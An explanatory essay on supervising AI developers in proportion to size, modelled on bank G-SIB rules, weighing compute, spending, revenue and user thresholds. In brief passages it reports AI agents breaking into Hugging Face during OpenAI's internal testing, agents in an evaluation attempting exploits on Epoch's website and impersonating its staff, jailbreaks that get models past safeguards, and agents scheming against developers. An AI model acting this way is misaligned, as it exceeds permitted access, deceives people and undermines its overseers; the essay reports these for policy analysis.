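# Supervising AI developers according to their size and reach

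## How bank supervision grows with size, and what is proposed for AI

Bank supervisors watch large banks more closely than small ones because the collapse of a large bank harms people who never did business with it. The practice took its present form after the 2007–08 financial crisis, when governments agreed to impose extra requirements on the few dozen banks whose failure would do the most damage. A 2026 proposal would place the largest AI developers under similar supervision. How well the comparison holds depends on what the banking rules do and which dangers they were designed to prevent.

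In this field, regulation means writing rules, and supervision means the continuing oversight of a firm by officials who can inspect it, demand information and press for changes. In June 2013, for example, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority asked two firms for plans to raise their capital to 3% of total assets, according to *Bank capital and liquidity* by Farag, Harland and Nixon. This was supervision because it was a request to particular firms about their own balance sheets, whereas a minimum ratio that binds every bank is regulation.

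Supervisory intensity is how many staff watch a firm, how often, with how much access, and how ready they are to step in. Banks vary widely. The Kansas City Fed's *Understanding the Bank Capital Analysis* counts 3,894 American community banks at the end of 2022, each with under $10 billion in assets. At the other extreme, 29 global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, face the strictest international standards.

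### What capital does

A bank funds its lending mostly with deposits, bonds, and loans from other banks. Capital is the part of its funding that it never has to repay, chiefly the shareholders' investment and past profits that the bank kept. It is special because it can absorb losses. The bank has already lent or invested this money, so Farag and colleagues think it misleading to say that a bank "holds" capital or "sets it aside". People often use these phrases, and even the Bank of England's *What is capital?* uses the second.

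In their illustration, a bank lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to default. If it charges slightly more than 5% interest, it still gets its £100 back, so the interest covers the expected losses. If twelve people default, the bank collects only about £93. If shareholders had put up £10 of the original £100, they take the loss and the depositors who supplied the other £90 are safe. If shareholders had put up only £5, the bank owes depositors £95 but has only £93, so it is insolvent.

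Some assets are much likelier to go bad than others, so regulators multiply each one by a percentage that reflects its risk. The sum of the results is the bank's risk-weighted assets. Take a bank with £4 million of capital and £100 million of assets, and, for illustration, weights of 0% for government bonds and 100% for business loans:

Risk-weighted assets = (£60m of bonds × 0%) + (£40m of loans × 100%) = £40m
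Capital ratio = £4m ÷ £40m = 10%

If the bank sells all its bonds and makes business loans with the money, its risk-weighted assets rise to £100 million and its ratio drops to 4%, although the bank is no bigger than before. The basic capital rule therefore depends on how risky a bank's assets are. The largest banks face extra requirements on top of this rule, for a different reason.

### Why losses at a large bank spread

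Banks borrow from one another, so when one defaults, its lenders lose money. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) describe two simple shapes these ties can take. In a chain, a default spreads from one bank to the next and the losses add up. In a hub-and-spoke system, many small firms depend on one large firm, and trouble at the large firm spreads to all of them.

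Banks also hold similar assets. When a distressed bank sells assets quickly, their price falls, and every other bank that holds them takes a loss, including banks that never dealt with the seller.

Banks are also vulnerable to runs. Depositors can withdraw their money at any time, but the bank's loans are repaid over years, so even a healthy bank cannot pay everyone at once. Bernanke (2010), who chaired the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, through the crisis, explained to the official inquiry why a run can be self-reinforcing. An investor who knows that the rumours about a firm are false may still do best by joining the run, since few firms survive selling all their assets at fire-sale prices. When one bank fails, depositors at banks with similar loans also start to worry about their own money.

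In 2007 IKB, a German bank, had an off-balance-sheet vehicle that borrowed short-term to buy long-term securities. None of those securities was in default and only some had any connection with subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit), but lenders grew worried and stopped renewing their loans. On 30 July IKB announced that it needed outside support. In August the American market for this kind of borrowing shrank by almost $200 billion, and cautious lenders pulled back even from vehicles that probably held no subprime debt. Bernanke concluded that subprime losses were too small relative to world markets to explain what followed, and that the damage came from the weak structure through which the losses passed. He was a participant and his account spreads the blame widely, but the sequence of events supports it. IKB was only a medium-sized bank, which is a reason for caution in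 judging a bank's danger by the size of its balance sheet.

### The firms that governments would not let fail

By 2008 the trouble had reached firms whose collapse governments feared more than the cost of saving them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Governmental Rescues of “Too-Big-to-Fail” Financial Institutions* (2010) describes the American rescues of the investment bank Bear Stearns, the insurer AIG and the bank Wachovia, and the government takeover of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Two other large firms, Lehman Brothers and Washington Mutual, failed.

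Lehman and AIG faced collapse within days of each other that September, and the government saved only AIG. *Why the Fed saved AIG and not Lehman* (Barr, 2010) reports that the inquiry's vice chairman asked Bernanke to explain the difference. According to WBUR's *Bernanke* (2010), he answered that Lehman had too little collateral for the Federal Reserve to lend against. Lehman's former chief executive had testified the day before that officials could have saved the firm but refused. After Lehman collapsed, investors pulled money out of money market funds, which many people had treated as a safe place for cash.

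AIG, which was not a bank, had too little capital to back its large positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when someone else's debt goes bad. Bernanke attributed the wider consequences to AIG's size and its close ties with other important firms and markets. Cecchetti and colleagues add that even the firms on the other side of AIG's contracts could not see most of its exposures.

"Too big to fail" is the belief that a government would rescue a firm because its collapse would do too much damage. Promising not to rescue firms again does little to change this belief. According to Courthouse News, Bernanke reasoned that few governments will accept economic devastation when a rescue costs less, and that investors know this whatever the current administration has promised. The belief does harm even when no firm needs rescuing, through what economists call moral hazard. Lenders who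 expect a bailout stop worrying about a bank's health and charge it less interest, and the bank takes more risk with the cheap money.

When a bank's risks go wrong, people outside the bank are harmed too. According to the Bank of England, the UK government bailed out several banks, and the country still had its deepest recession for 80 years, with a million more people out of work.

### Protecting one firm and protecting the system

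Before the crisis, a supervisor could look at each bank in turn, find each one sound, and miss the danger. A bank that fears a run might sell loans and buy government bonds, which is prudent for that bank. But if every bank does this, the supply of government bonds stays the same, so their price rises. The prices of other assets fall, and lending to ordinary businesses largely stops.

Microprudential rules keep individual firms sound, while macroprudential rules address risks to the whole system, including shared exposures and ties between firms. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority supervises individual banks, and the Financial Policy Committee inside the Bank of England looks for risks across the system. Neither job requires preventing every bank failure. Farag and colleagues say explicitly that some banks will fail, and that the authority's task is then to keep the failure from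 interrupting the services people rely on.

A firm's systemic importance is how much its failure would harm people and firms other than its owners, creditors and customers. Reformers created four regulatory tools for the most systemically important banks.

The first is designation, the formal act that places a bank in the stricter category. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial authorities, publishes the list of designated banks each November, using a scoring method in which size is one of five factors. The November 2026 list again has 29 banks, with JPMorgan Chase alone in the highest occupied group and 16 banks in the lowest, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026).

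Designated banks must hold extra capital, ranging from 1.0% of risk-weighted assets in the lowest group to 3.5% in the highest, according to BIS's *The G-SIB framework* (2018). The highest group was deliberately left empty so that its rate would deter banks from growing.

 

If a bank enters that group, the standard-setters will add another above it. G-SIBs must also issue debt that can absorb losses once their capital is gone.

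Under closer supervision, officials expect more of these banks in managing risk, gathering data about it, governing themselves and checking their own work. A resolution plan, or living will, sets out in advance how to wind up or restructure a failed bank while its vital services continue. Every bank on the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) is subject to all of these requirements.

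FSB (2021) concluded that the reforms had reduced both systemic risk and moral hazard, but that gaps remained. The FSB had helped design the reforms it was evaluating, and it acknowledged that its evidence on resolution was indirect because few banks had gone through it in the previous decade. The case for higher capital is better established than the case that living wills work when a bank fails.

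### The AI side

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model predicts its training data well. Further training shapes how it behaves. The developer sells access to the model, builds it into products, and uses it for its own research.

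Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Cecchetti and colleagues call any model above 10^23 operations "large-scale", a threshold roughly a thousandth of that figure.

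Runs of this size are so expensive that few companies attempt them. Cecchetti and colleagues found that thousands of businesses use AI models that trace back to a very small number of providers, and that changing provider can be costly. They estimated that ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025. This arrangement looks much like the hub and its spokes. But AI developers are not financial institutions, so the officials who monitor systemic risk in finance have no authority over them.

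*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) argues that AI policy has repeated the pre-2008 mistake of relying on microprudential supervision, because capability tests and company safety policies cover one model or release at a time. The paper proposes adding macroprudential supervision, including a category of "Systemically Important AI Institution" modelled on the G-SIB list. The category would cover laboratories whose capabilities, concentration of compute or place in other firms' systems would make their "failure or compromise" matter to the whole sector. Safeguards would grow with a laboratory's overall footprint, regardless of any single model's properties, and small and open-source projects would be exempt from the heavy duties.

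This design has not been put into practice. Mehta would start with a voluntary pilot, limited to the systems that laboratories use internally, and says that neither of the American agencies involved has the power to compel reports. The more basic difficulty is defining "failure or compromise". A bank fails when it runs out of money or cannot access its money in time, but an AI developer can fail in three quite different ways.

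A developer fails financially when it runs out of money. Investors might stop funding a company that spends more on data centres than it earns, and its customers would then have to find another supplier quickly.

In a service failure, a developer's models stop working or go wrong for many users at once. The nearest precedent is from ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows machines, and people had to repair each one by hand. A bad update to a widely used model could do something similar, even if its developer, like CrowdStrike, was not short of money.

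In a safety failure, the developer's models cause or enable serious harm. Mehta gives the example of a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. Someone discovers it on one laboratory's system, and it then works on similar systems elsewhere before any laboratory can react. An attacker could use it to get help with a cyberattack even if every company involved stayed solvent and every service kept running.

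One kind of failure can lead to another, since a grave enough safety failure could end in a shutdown and then in bankruptcy, but the remedies differ. Extra capital, for example, would help a developer survive a bad year but would do nothing to stop a jailbreak. Anyone designing a regime for AI developers has to test each choice against all three kinds of failure, from what to measure to how to plan for a collapse.

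## Judging whether a larger developer is a riskier one

Five arguments support closer supervision of larger AI developers. Three concern risk: more people depend on a large developer, a fault in its model reaches all of them at once, and it runs the most capable models before anyone else does. The other two are that supervisors are scarce and that the fixed cost of compliance burdens small firms most. These two would hold even if large developers were no more dangerous than small ones, so they do not show that larger developers are riskier. The main counterargument is that dangerous capabilities spread beyond the largest firms.

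### How harm grows with the number of users

Size affects the damage from a failure more clearly than it affects the chance of one:

Expected harm = probability of failure × harm if it happens

Suppose a large developer has 100 times as many users as a small one, but half as many outages because its engineers are better. If each user loses the same amount in each outage, the large developer's outages still cause 50 times as much harm. A supervisor can therefore have good reason to watch a large developer even if it is better run than its smaller rivals.

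Short outages of widely used models are already routine. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, which tracks users' complaints, listed 22 ChatGPT incidents in the year to 3 September 2026, with about 22 and a half hours of downtime, or roughly 0.26% of the year. For most people, an hour without a chatbot is an inconvenience.

The harm depends heavily on whether users can easily switch to another supplier. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday can switch to a rival immediately, but a bank that has built a model into its fraud checks must first find and test a replacement. Each counts as one user, although the bank's dependence is the kind that makes a supplier systemically important. Cecchetti and colleagues add that a lack of substitutes may become obvious only in a crisis.

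Competing AI services can also fail at the same time. Schoon (2026), in *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down*, reported simultaneous outages at three competitors on 3 September 2026. Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, reported more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States alone. A company that planned to switch from ChatGPT to Claude in an emergency could not have relied on that plan that morning, whatever the cause of the outages.

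Some of the dependence is on companies other than the developer. Steven Maijoor, chair of supervision at the Dutch central bank, warned in Bloomberg Law's *AI Raises Big Tech’s Systemic Threat to EU Banks, Watchdog Warns* (2025) that using more AI means relying more on firms outside Europe. European banks already run much of their infrastructure on cloud services from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. A supervisor who ranks developers by number of users could overlook a cloud company that several developers rely on.

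### One fault in many places

In work for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, Cecchetti and colleagues examined the danger of common dependence. They started with the runs, shared exposures and ties between firms that spread losses in 2008, and added heavy borrowing and services with few suppliers. They then asked which features of AI make each of these five sources of financial crises worse.

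In their assessment, the difficulty of monitoring AI systems worsens all five. The small number of providers and the similarity of their models each worsen four of them. Suppose twenty banks use the same model to judge borrowers, and a corrupt update makes it too optimistic. All twenty then make bad loans in the same month. A traditional stress test could easily miss this because it traces what banks owe one another, and these banks may have no debts to each other.

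Discovering the fault can do further damage. If all twenty banks stop trusting the model on the same day, they may all try to sell the same loans. Research that Cecchetti and colleagues review suggests that people who see an algorithm make a mistake lose trust in it faster than they would in another person. A court could cause a similar shock without any technical fault by ruling that a developer had no right to the data it used to train a popular model.

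The ESRB report describes channels through which harm could spread but does not estimate how much harm spreads through each. Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a feature of AI that worsens two sources of risk could be more dangerous than one that worsens four. They also point out that dependence on common suppliers is older than AI. Four companies already supply more than half the market for financial risk management systems.

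Most of the proposed remedies apply to the financial firms that use AI. Regulators would adjust capital and liquidity requirements to allow for faster runs and more cyberattacks, and could ask a bank that uses AI imprudently to hold more capital. Exchanges would rely more on circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too far. Firms would label products that depend on AI and show that they understand the systems they use. Competition and consumer protection policy would address providers' market power.

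Only one of the new requirements would clearly bind the developers. Cecchetti and colleagues suggest giving AI providers "skin in the game", a stake in the outcome, much as investors expect hedge fund managers to put their own money into their funds. This would work only if the law made clear who is responsible when an AI system causes harm, and it often does not.

The report's overall view is that existing tools, once adjusted, will probably keep the financial system resilient, except against provider concentration, model uniformity and cyberattacks, which may need "fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework". Concentration and uniformity are the risks that supervision by size would address, so the report gives good reasons to worry about large developers but much less guidance on what to do about them. Its conclusions are also extrapolated from AI as it stood in autumn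 2025, and it says that later advances might call for an entirely new approach.

The risk from uniformity depends on how many people use copies of a model, which may not match the size of the company that made it. If a small developer gives a model away and thousands of companies build on it, their products can all have its faults. A large developer that runs its model on its own servers can at least correct a fault for everyone at once.

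### Capable models before release

Developers test their models and use them internally before releasing them, so the world's most capable models may for a time have no outside users. During OpenAI's internal testing in July 2026, its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry by outside evaluators. A law that applied only to released models, or only to companies with many customers, might not cover this kind of harm.

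Size is a fairly good guide to a developer's risk, because so few companies can afford to work at the frontier. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted between five and ten frontier developers in the United States. They argue that the law should cover these companies as organisations, partly because some dangers have little to do with any one model. For example, an employee might sabotage an internal safety system or leak a secret training method.

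Smaller organisations run capable agents too. Epoch AI reported that in October 2026, during an alignment evaluation involving the outside evaluator Trajectory Labs, agents attempted exploits on Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data, and the episode was far less serious than the one at Hugging Face, but a regime that covered only the largest developers would not have covered Trajectory Labs. The danger comes from running capable agents without adequate restraints, and the largest developers are the most likely to run the most capable ones.

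### Scarce supervisors and fixed costs

Few people understand frontier models well enough to supervise their developers, and governments have to compete with technology companies, banks and hedge funds to hire those who do. A government that hires 60 of them can assign six to each developer if the law covers ten developers, but if it covers 300, each person has to watch five and will probably do little more than read their paperwork. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this point about American regulators, who have little technical expertise and could waste it on systems well behind the frontier. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which such a law would cover.

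Cecchetti and colleagues are just as worried about staffing, and conclude that authorities in different countries should pool their experts. Pooling would ease the shortage, but supervisors would still have to decide which companies to watch. The shortage is a good reason to keep the list short. Size is an attractive criterion mainly because it is easy to observe, but supervisors could instead test models for dangerous capabilities or ask which developers' customers would find it hardest to leave.

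Compliance costs can weigh more heavily on small developers than on large ones. Suppose that testing, reporting and audits cost any developer $5 million a year. For a company that spends $40 billion a year on compute, roughly Anthropic's rate in late 2026, that is about 0.01% of its compute spending. For a start-up with a budget of $50 million, it is 10% of the budget, enough to decide whether the company survives. Heavy duties for all developers could therefore protect the largest from competition.

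If a small firm's model could help someone build a weapon, exempting the firm from a safety test because it struggles to pay for one would leave the danger in place. A government could instead pay for the test, or require only the tests that matter most. Cost is a convincing reason to exempt small firms from paperwork, but a weaker reason to exempt them from duties that prevent severe harm.

### How quickly capability spreads

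If only the largest developers could ever produce a dangerous capability, supervising them would be enough. One reason to doubt this is the falling price of AI. For Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, describe the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, at different points in time. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, which leaves 53% of it after three months and about 8% after a year:

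0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 ≈ 0.08

The price of a given level of AI performance falls roughly 13-fold each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to about 4.7-fold a year after two years. An ability therefore gets cheaper fastest when supervisors have had the least time to study it.

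These figures are better evidence about users than about developers. Both o3 and Luna came from OpenAI, so in this example the price fell sharply within one of the largest companies. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) uses the same research to argue that open models threaten the frontier companies less than they seem to, because those companies keep cutting their own costs. The figures also measure the price of using a model, while training a new one may remain very expensive.

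The rate at which prices fall is also uncertain. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research that found prices falling about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only about threefold on another. Even at the slower rate, many more people would be able to afford a new ability within a few years.

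Open-weight models are better evidence that capability spreads between developers. A model's weights are its parameters, and when a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run or change the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for each major open-weight model as the number of days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high to when the open-weight model's weights became public.

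The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released a model with the same score. On 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind by this measure but still led all open-weight models, scoring 337 against 368 for the best proprietary model. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. The lag has been short for years. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025.

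Ranking these companies by size would not rank them by the capability of their models. Amazon is one of the largest companies in the world, but its best open model is about three months behind Moonshot's. When Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3, Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* described the company as keeping pace with Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources". A threshold based on company revenue would apply to Amazon long before it applied to Moonshot.

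Other estimates of the lag are longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, which may explain the difference. Raschka's estimate of three months could therefore be too short. He also notes that proprietary labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

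General benchmarks are also an indirect measure of danger, since a model can be good at mathematics without being much help to an attacker. And running a free model still costs money. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, so even at half a byte per parameter its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, which calls for a data centre. Models small enough for a home computer take longer to catch up, although Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts their lag at a year or less.

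A capability that begins at the largest developers may reach well-equipped organisations within months, and ordinary computers in perhaps a year. This is a serious objection to treating size as a measure of safety risk. Supervising the largest developers is still useful, because whoever can see inside them gets early warning of what will soon be widely available. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard gathering such evidence as perhaps the main task of frontier regulation for now. A few months' notice could let software companies fix weaknesses before attackers have the tools to find them, but supervision would not stop those tools from spreading.

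### Reach after the weights are public

A developer's size is a poor guide to its model's reach once it has published the model's weights. Other companies can then run the model on their own servers and sell access to customers who never have to deal with the developer. A small company with very little revenue could therefore have a very widely used model.

Publishing a model changes the harm from each kind of failure. If the developer goes bankrupt, the copies keep working, so the service need not end. If the developer's own servers go down, customers of other hosts may not notice. But a safety failure becomes much harder to reverse, because the developer cannot recall the copies or force anyone to install a correction. Cecchetti and colleagues likewise suggest that decentralised models could reduce dependence on a few providers but could also escape oversight and create unpredictable exposures.

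### Which measure fits which failure

A legislator who scales supervision with size has to choose a measure of size, and the common measures identify different companies. Training compute is the measure most directly related to capability, but the relationship is loose. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that when a Californian bill proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2024, no research had shown that models above it were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI soon released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold.

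Spending shows which developers can afford frontier experiments, but it also includes the cost of serving ordinary customers. Comparing spending with revenue gives some idea of how long a developer could last if investors stopped funding it. Revenue and user numbers are better measures of how much customers depend on a developer, though a developer can earn a great deal from customers who could easily leave. The number of users may hardly matter for misuse, since one capable attacker can be enough to cause harm.

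In the table, "plausible" means there is a clear reason for the measure to rise with the risk or the harm. "Assumed" means the link depends on something the measure does not capture. None of these links is backed by the kind of loss data that banks have for loans.

| Failure | Training compute | Spending | Revenue | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial:** the developer runs out of money | Assumed. Compute is expensive, but a rich parent company may pay for it. | Plausible when compared with revenue and cash. High spending alone may only reflect high sales. | Plausible when compared with spending. Revenue alone is no guide to solvency. | Assumed for the chance of failure, since free users add costs. Plausible for the number of people it would affect. |
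| **Service:** models stop working or go wrong for many users | Assumed. A model can take enormous compute to train and have few users. | Assumed. Money spent on research creates no dependence. | Plausible for paying businesses. It misses free users and copies on other companies' servers. | Plausible for models that the developer runs itself, if switching is hard. It misses copies elsewhere. |
| **Safety:** models cause or enable serious harm | Plausible at the frontier, but weaker as smaller models catch up. | Plausible for harm from internal testing. Assumed for misuse, since cheaper developers can come close to the frontier. | Assumed. A model can be dangerous before anyone pays for it. | Plausible for faults that harm ordinary users. Assumed for misuse, where one attacker may be enough. |

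## Choosing what to measure: compute, spending, revenue, users or capability

A legislator who wants to supervise the largest AI developers has to choose a quantity that can be measured. The developer will usually measure it first, and has a reason to undercount if a high number brings new duties. The quantity also has to keep its meaning as the technology changes, and AI may change enough to make that difficult within only a year or two.

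### Models, uses and companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan sort the options by what triggers the duties. A model-based trigger is a property of a model, such as its training compute. A use-based trigger is something people do with AI, such as deciding who gets a loan. An entity-based trigger is a fact about the company, such as how much it spends on research.

Use-based rules are a poor fit for supervision that grows with the size of the developer, because they fall mostly on the many businesses that use AI. One such bill, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect a person's access to work, insurance, education and similar things. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer could have come under it by advertising a job on social media, since the site's algorithm decides who sees the post.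 Users also cannot do much about dangers that arise in training, such as a model's tendency to deceive them, which they are badly placed to detect.

That leaves properties of models and properties of companies. Most early proposals chose a property of models, training compute.

### Training compute

Compute has several advantages as a measure. Early in the debate, Toner and Fist summarised a series of workshops on defining frontier AI, and described compute as fairly easy to define, measure and verify. More compute generally meant a more capable model, and a high threshold automatically exempted small developers. A developer can also estimate the figure before a training run starts, which gives a supervisor time to act. The supervisor could check the figure against a second source, because a handful of companies run the large data centres and could report their biggest customers.

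Ball and Ramakrishnan dispute the claim that compute is easy to define. Developers now train models partly on synthetic data, and using other models to generate that data takes compute too. Training runs often crash and restart from an earlier saved point, so developers repeat some of the work. Some experimental techniques use a lot of compute but add nothing to the finished model. A legislator has to decide whether to count each of these uses of compute.

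The answers can decide whether the law applies. Take an invented developer facing a threshold of 10^26 operations:

| Work | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers to set tasks | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Work repeated after crashes | 0.5 × 10^25 |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^25 |

The first two rows add up to 9.2 × 10^25, and adding the repeated work brings the total to 9.7 × 10^25. Both figures are below the threshold. Adding the synthetic data as well raises the total to 1.12 × 10^26, and the developer is covered. If one American state counted synthetic data and another did not, the same model would be a regulated frontier model only in the first.

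Two further problems are harder to solve through careful drafting. If a model keeps learning after its release, all the compute used to run it might count as training, and a popular model could then cross the threshold because many people used it. A developer might also use a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then train a successor that stays below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the successor should also be covered, and what should happen if human researchers contributed half the idea. They object that each of these questions has several possible answers, that a statute must pick one in precise language, and that the engineering keeps changing.

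Developers would have a strong incentive to favour the lowest count. Toner and Fist draw a comparison with the American rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. Regulators who expected similar avoidance from AI developers would have to audit their training records, and expert staff would spend their time on bookkeeping.

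Small reasoning models expose a different weakness of compute thresholds, because they can stay below them without any attempt at evasion. When the thresholds first appeared, pretraining took about 99% of a model's training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that 10 to 20% of training compute was used after pretraining. That stage greatly improved models' abilities with relatively little compute. OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only months after o1 came out, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think o3-mini is unlikely to have crossed 10^26.

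Reasoning models also perform better when they have longer to think. That extra work happens during inference, the running of a finished model, so a training threshold doesn't count it. If a company uses ten times as much compute on each answer, or sets a hundred copies of a small model to work on parts of one task, the results may improve a lot while the training figure stays the same.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, makes the same criticism of the EU's AI Act, whose threshold refers to the cumulative compute used for training. That wording would have to be read very broadly to cover the real source of a reasoning model's ability. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, but Caputo expects the compute threshold to decide most cases in practice, because officials have too little time to examine every model.

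Caputo also suspected that pretraining was nearing its limits, but that view is now out of date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's own figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The link between pretraining and progress has therefore returned, but it was weak for so long that a law relying on it would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

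A fixed compute threshold can miss a small, dangerous model, and as it ages it also covers too many ordinary ones. As compute gets cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, including many far behind the frontier. The sponsors of California's 2024 bill tried to address this by adding a second condition, that the model's training compute had cost at least $100 million.

### Spending on research

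Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to measure a company's spending. In their example, the law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on covered research and development in the last calendar year, or that plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means developing or training models on large and varied data with the aim of handling a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people do, or better. They stress that the amount is only illustrative and that a legislator could count compute spending alone.

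This definition leaves out a company that merely buys a lot of AI. It also avoids the question of where one model ends and the next begins, which is hard to settle when developers constantly adjust and recombine their models. The clause about plans would cover a well-funded newcomer before its first big training run, although planned spending is easier to revise than a record of past spending.

Accountants and auditors already know how to check spending, but separating research spending from the rest is difficult. The same chips can answer customers' questions in the afternoon and train a new model overnight, and only the training is covered research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures the company proposes to make public, so developers can evidently track the split. Anthropic also plans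 to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures. Separating the spending will get harder as AI agents take over research, because running a finished model will then often be research spending too.

A developer that spends $1.5 billion a year could try to evade a spending trigger by splitting into five subsidiaries that spend $300 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has tools for this kind of evasion. Banking regulators test whether companies are under common control, labour law has a test for integrated enterprises, and courts can disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. An attempt would also be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier.

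The reply is convincing for companies within one group, but it does not cover a developer that buys training data, or a half-finished model to build on, from an independent supplier. The supplier's research costs appear in its own accounts, and regulators applying a test of common control would not add them to the developer's.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a spending trigger to need less frequent revision than a compute threshold, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do. This has held up only in part, since budgets have changed much more than the list of leading companies has. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Anthropic's annual rate of spending on compute and infrastructure rose about 90-fold between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. A $1 billion trigger might well have missed Anthropic in 2023, when it was already a leading developer. By late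 2026 it was spending $1 billion on compute and infrastructure in less than two weeks, though some of that went on serving customers.

They concede more to the objection that a spending trigger covers too few developers. They accept that a law covering only the biggest spenders might be inadequate if models well behind the frontier could help large numbers of people build biological weapons. They would still keep the trigger, because the most advanced systems will bring dangers of their own, such as agents that scheme against their developers during training.

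They admit that they have no very good answer for everything behind the frontier. If a manageable number of smaller firms produced the dangerous models, a second regime could cover those firms. Otherwise governments might have to restrict who may possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are most confident in recommending heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

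This concession matters more now than it did in July 2025, since Moonshot has come within months of the frontier on far smaller resources.

### Revenue

Revenue can depend on accounting choices, although it seems to be the most solid of these numbers because auditors examine it and every company has to calculate it. In September 2026, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The figures differ because they count sales through partners differently, not because OpenAI lost customers.

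Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use an AI model and the provider keeps $20. Anthropic's method records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's $20 as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which here would be $80. The developer keeps $80 either way. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, and the choice depends on details such as which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to show investors what OpenAI's revenue would be under Anthropic's method. A month earlier, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) had warned that this difference meant the two companies' headline numbers were not comparable.

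If the law set the threshold at $60 billion, it would cover OpenAI if full sales were counted, but not if only the developer's own share were. A developer close to the threshold might even rewrite its contracts with cloud providers so that it could record less revenue. A legislator can prevent most of this by prescribing one method for everyone. The better method depends on the law's purpose. Full sales are a closer guide to how much customers rely on a developer, and so to the damage a service failure would cause. If the concern is financial failure, the developer's own share is more useful because it better reflects the money available to pay its bills.

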